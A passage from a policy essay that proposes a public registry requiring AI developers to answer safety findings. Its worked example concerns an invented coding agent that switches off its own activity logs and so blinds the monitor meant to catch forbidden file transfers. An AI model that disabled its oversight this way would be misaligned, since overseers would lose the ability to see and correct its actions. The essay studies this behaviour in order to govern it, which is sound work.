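1. **Which findings count.** Anyone may send a finding to the registry. The developer has to reply if the finding is adverse, concerns an identifiable model and includes enough detail for somebody to repeat the test. The risk must appear in a law or in any large developer's safety framework, so a company cannot shorten its own list of duties by writing a thin framework.

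2. **What would settle it.** The sender proposes a test for closing each recommendation. The registry can correct an unreasonable one before the developer replies.

3. **What the reply contains.** Within 30 days the developer repeats the recommendation word for word and accepts it, accepts part of it or refuses. An acceptance needs dates. A refusal needs reasons, evidence and any alternative measures. If the danger is urgent, the developer has three days to describe its temporary precautions.

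4. **Who decides disputes.** A panel with no stake in the result judges whether the reasons hold. The developer cannot close a recommendation itself.

5. **What the public sees.** The registry lists each accepted finding at once and later publishes it with the reply.

6. **What brings a penalty.** The authority can fine a developer for silence, for a false statement or for missing its own deadline without explanation. A reasoned refusal costs nothing under this rule, even if the panel disagrees with it. Regulators keep whatever other powers they have to restrict a dangerous model.

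If the fine were 0.01% of annual revenue for each day without a reply, a company with revenue of $20 billion would owe $2 million a day, twice SB 53's maximum for an entire violation.

The rule also draws on the experiments. Before release, the developer files short predictions about how its model will behave, with reasons, knowing that an unidentified panel may later compare the predictions with the model's actual behavior.

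### One finding, day by day

Larkfield, the invented developer, is about to release an agent that writes and runs code. Larkfield predicts that the agent will interfere with its own activity logs in fewer than 1% of tasks. A university team then gives the agent 120 tasks in which logging slows the work down, and the agent switches the logging off in 18 of them.

The team recommends that Larkfield block the agent from changing log settings. It also recommends that the agent not run unsupervised on Larkfield's research computers until Larkfield can show that its internal monitoring works without those logs.

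| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team sends its finding to the registry, which forwards it to Larkfield |
| 5 | The registry accepts the finding and lists it publicly |
| 15 | After questions from Larkfield, the team withdraws two doubtful cases, leaving 16 of 120 |
| 30 | Larkfield accepts the first recommendation and refuses the second |
| 37 | The registry publishes the finding and the reply |
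| 40 | The team disputes the refusal |
| 60 | The team tests Larkfield's fix on 300 new tasks, and the agent still switches off the logs in two |
| 65 | The panel rejects Larkfield's reason for refusing |
| 75 | Larkfield sends a second reply with an alternative measure |
| 95 | An improved fix passes, with no failures in 300 tasks |
| 130 | The panel tests the alternative measure, and it passes |
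| 365 | The registry has both tests repeated on the current model |

**Notice and acceptance.** By day 5, a public listing shows that somebody has reported a problem with Larkfield's agent and that an answer is due on day 30. The listing names the subject but doesn't explain how to reproduce the behaviour. Because an unanswered entry would stay on the list, a company couldn't drop out unnoticed, as it could in METR's four-company pilot.

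Larkfield might complain that it already answers to the EU's AI Office, California, an Illinois auditor and various journalists. One registry file could serve all of them. The regulators could add questions to it, and Larkfield would answer each one once. Demands may still conflict. For example, a safety regulator might want Larkfield to keep complete records of the agent's sessions while a privacy regulator wants it to delete customers' data. The registry could not overrule either regulator, but Larkfield could state the conflict in its reply. The two regulators would then have to agree on an answer, say within 15 days, and the deadline for that question would be paused during that time.

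The Belfer Center study's 179 findings of significant risk average about four a month across all developers. The registry could probably handle that many, but a right to a reply would attract many more reports, some of them poor or generated by AI. It would need staff to reject those that nobody could reproduce. It should publish its reasons for each rejection, because otherwise it could dismiss valid complaints unnoticed.

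On day 30, Larkfield replies that it will fix the log settings by day 60. It refuses to stop using the agent internally, saying that a separate monitor watches its research computers. It supports this with a diagram of the monitor and a list of the internal projects that use the agent.

Larkfield has a good case for keeping both out of the public version. The diagram could help an attacker, and competitors could learn from the list what Larkfield is working on. Larkfield sends the authority the full reply and a redacted one for publication, with a reason for each redaction. In the week before publication, the authority restores any passages that would merely embarrass Larkfield. It can also delay publishing details of an attack until a fix is ready, up to a fixed limit.

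The public version still has to give the reason, which is that Larkfield relies on a separate monitor. A reader who cannot see the diagram can then ask whether the monitor is really separate. Nobody could have challenged a reply that said only that Larkfield had "robust internal safeguards", and the registry should treat such a reply as a failure to answer.

**The dispute.** The team suspects that the monitor reads the logs that the agent can switch off. Three panel members visit Larkfield and stage 100 forbidden file transfers on a test server, 50 with logging on and 50 with it off. The monitor detects 46 with logging on but only 7 with it off, so Larkfield's reason, though sincere, was wrong.

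The panel can reject the reason but cannot order Larkfield to stop. Larkfield replies again on day 75. It still refuses to suspend the agent, because its researchers depend on the agent, but a person will now approve each sensitive job. By day 120, Larkfield will install a second monitor that watches network traffic and does not need the logs. The panel sets a new closing test, which requires detecting at least 45 of 50 transfers both with logging on and with logging off. The new monitor detects 47 with logging on and 45 with it off.

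For the first 75 days, however, Larkfield ran the agent on its research computers with a monitor that the agent could blind. A duty to give reasons is too slow for a danger that might arise next week. If the panel found such a danger, it would have to alert an authority with emergency powers, such as the Commission in cases where the AI Act lets it order interim measures.

The design depends on the panel being willing to reject a bad excuse. Meta funds the trust that pays for its Oversight Board, and Meta also appoints the trustees, according to the Board's bylaws (2025). Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported the latest contribution, whose amount the Board did not disclose. The Board has often criticised Meta, but it would run out of money if Meta stopped paying.

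Kalkar and colleagues would instead charge developers a compulsory fee and have a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. They compare the current evaluation market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to one rating agency after another until they got the grade they wanted. They would also forbid evaluators to sell repairs or advice to the developers they test. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto.

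For Larkfield's case, the registry would draw the three members by lot from a qualified list, after removing anyone whom Larkfield had recently paid. Larkfield would learn their names only after filing its reply, so it could not tailor the reply to them. Members can also be captured through friendships, as Chiodo warned, or through shared views. Kalkar and colleagues point out that AI evaluators and developers' staff often have similar ideas about risk. One of the three could therefore come from another field, such as industrial safety or medical devices. The panel would lose some technical knowledge, but an outsider may be quicker to ask why an alarm shares a switch with the thing it guards.

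The authority can be captured too. If it accepts a weak answer over the panel's objection, it should have to publish its reasons, as the Secretary of Transportation does.

**The follow-up.** The university team had set the first closing test at no failures in 300 new tasks, and Larkfield's first fix failed it. If the agent still switched off the logs in 1% of such tasks, it would have about a 30% chance of getting through 120 of them without a failure (0.99 to the power of 120), but only about a 5% chance of getting through 300.

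Larkfield could also train the agent to pass this particular test. The team therefore keeps the 300 tasks secret until it has run them and writes new ones for the check a year later. If Larkfield has replaced the model by then, the recommendation applies to the new one. Without this rule, a developer could close any finding by releasing a new version.

The registry also records that Larkfield predicted a rate below 1% and that the team found 13%. The team had chosen tasks that tempted the agent, so this gap alone proves little. But if five of Larkfield's predictions in a row were too optimistic, a regulator would have good reason to discount the sixth.

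### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

Suppose a Larkfield engineer had noticed in the spring that an internal agent was switching off its logs, and had let it finish the job anyway. A report from the engineer would have warned everybody months earlier. But if the report could lead to a public file, a fine and perhaps a dismissal, the engineer might say nothing.

Aviation handles this with a separate reporting channel. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because crews were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then warns the FAA and the industry about hazards. The system has received more than two million reports.

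The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, unless the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred, and it can investigate using other evidence, such as radar data, even if the pilot reported the same events.

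This system gives investigators a lot of information about hazards but holds nobody to account, because the public cannot find out which airline a report concerned and no airline has to answer it. The system therefore cannot replace the NTSB or a duty to reply, and aviation has all three.

AI could also have both. A body with no power to punish would take confidential reports from developers' employees. In Larkfield's case, it could tell the panel that somebody had seen agents switch off logs on research computers, without revealing who saw it or where. The panel could then decide to test for this, but the authority could not use the report to fine Larkfield or the engineer.

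The protection should be narrower for the company than for its staff. A pilot who reports a mistake usually gained little from it, whereas a developer may have saved months by skipping a safeguard. If a confidential report gave Larkfield immunity, its lawyers would file one about every problem they expected outsiders to discover. The FAA treats companies differently from individuals. It generally forgoes a fine if an airline promptly discloses an unintentional violation, stops it and carries out a fix that the FAA accepts. A developer that came forward in the same way could get a reduced fine or none, but it would still have to reply to the public.
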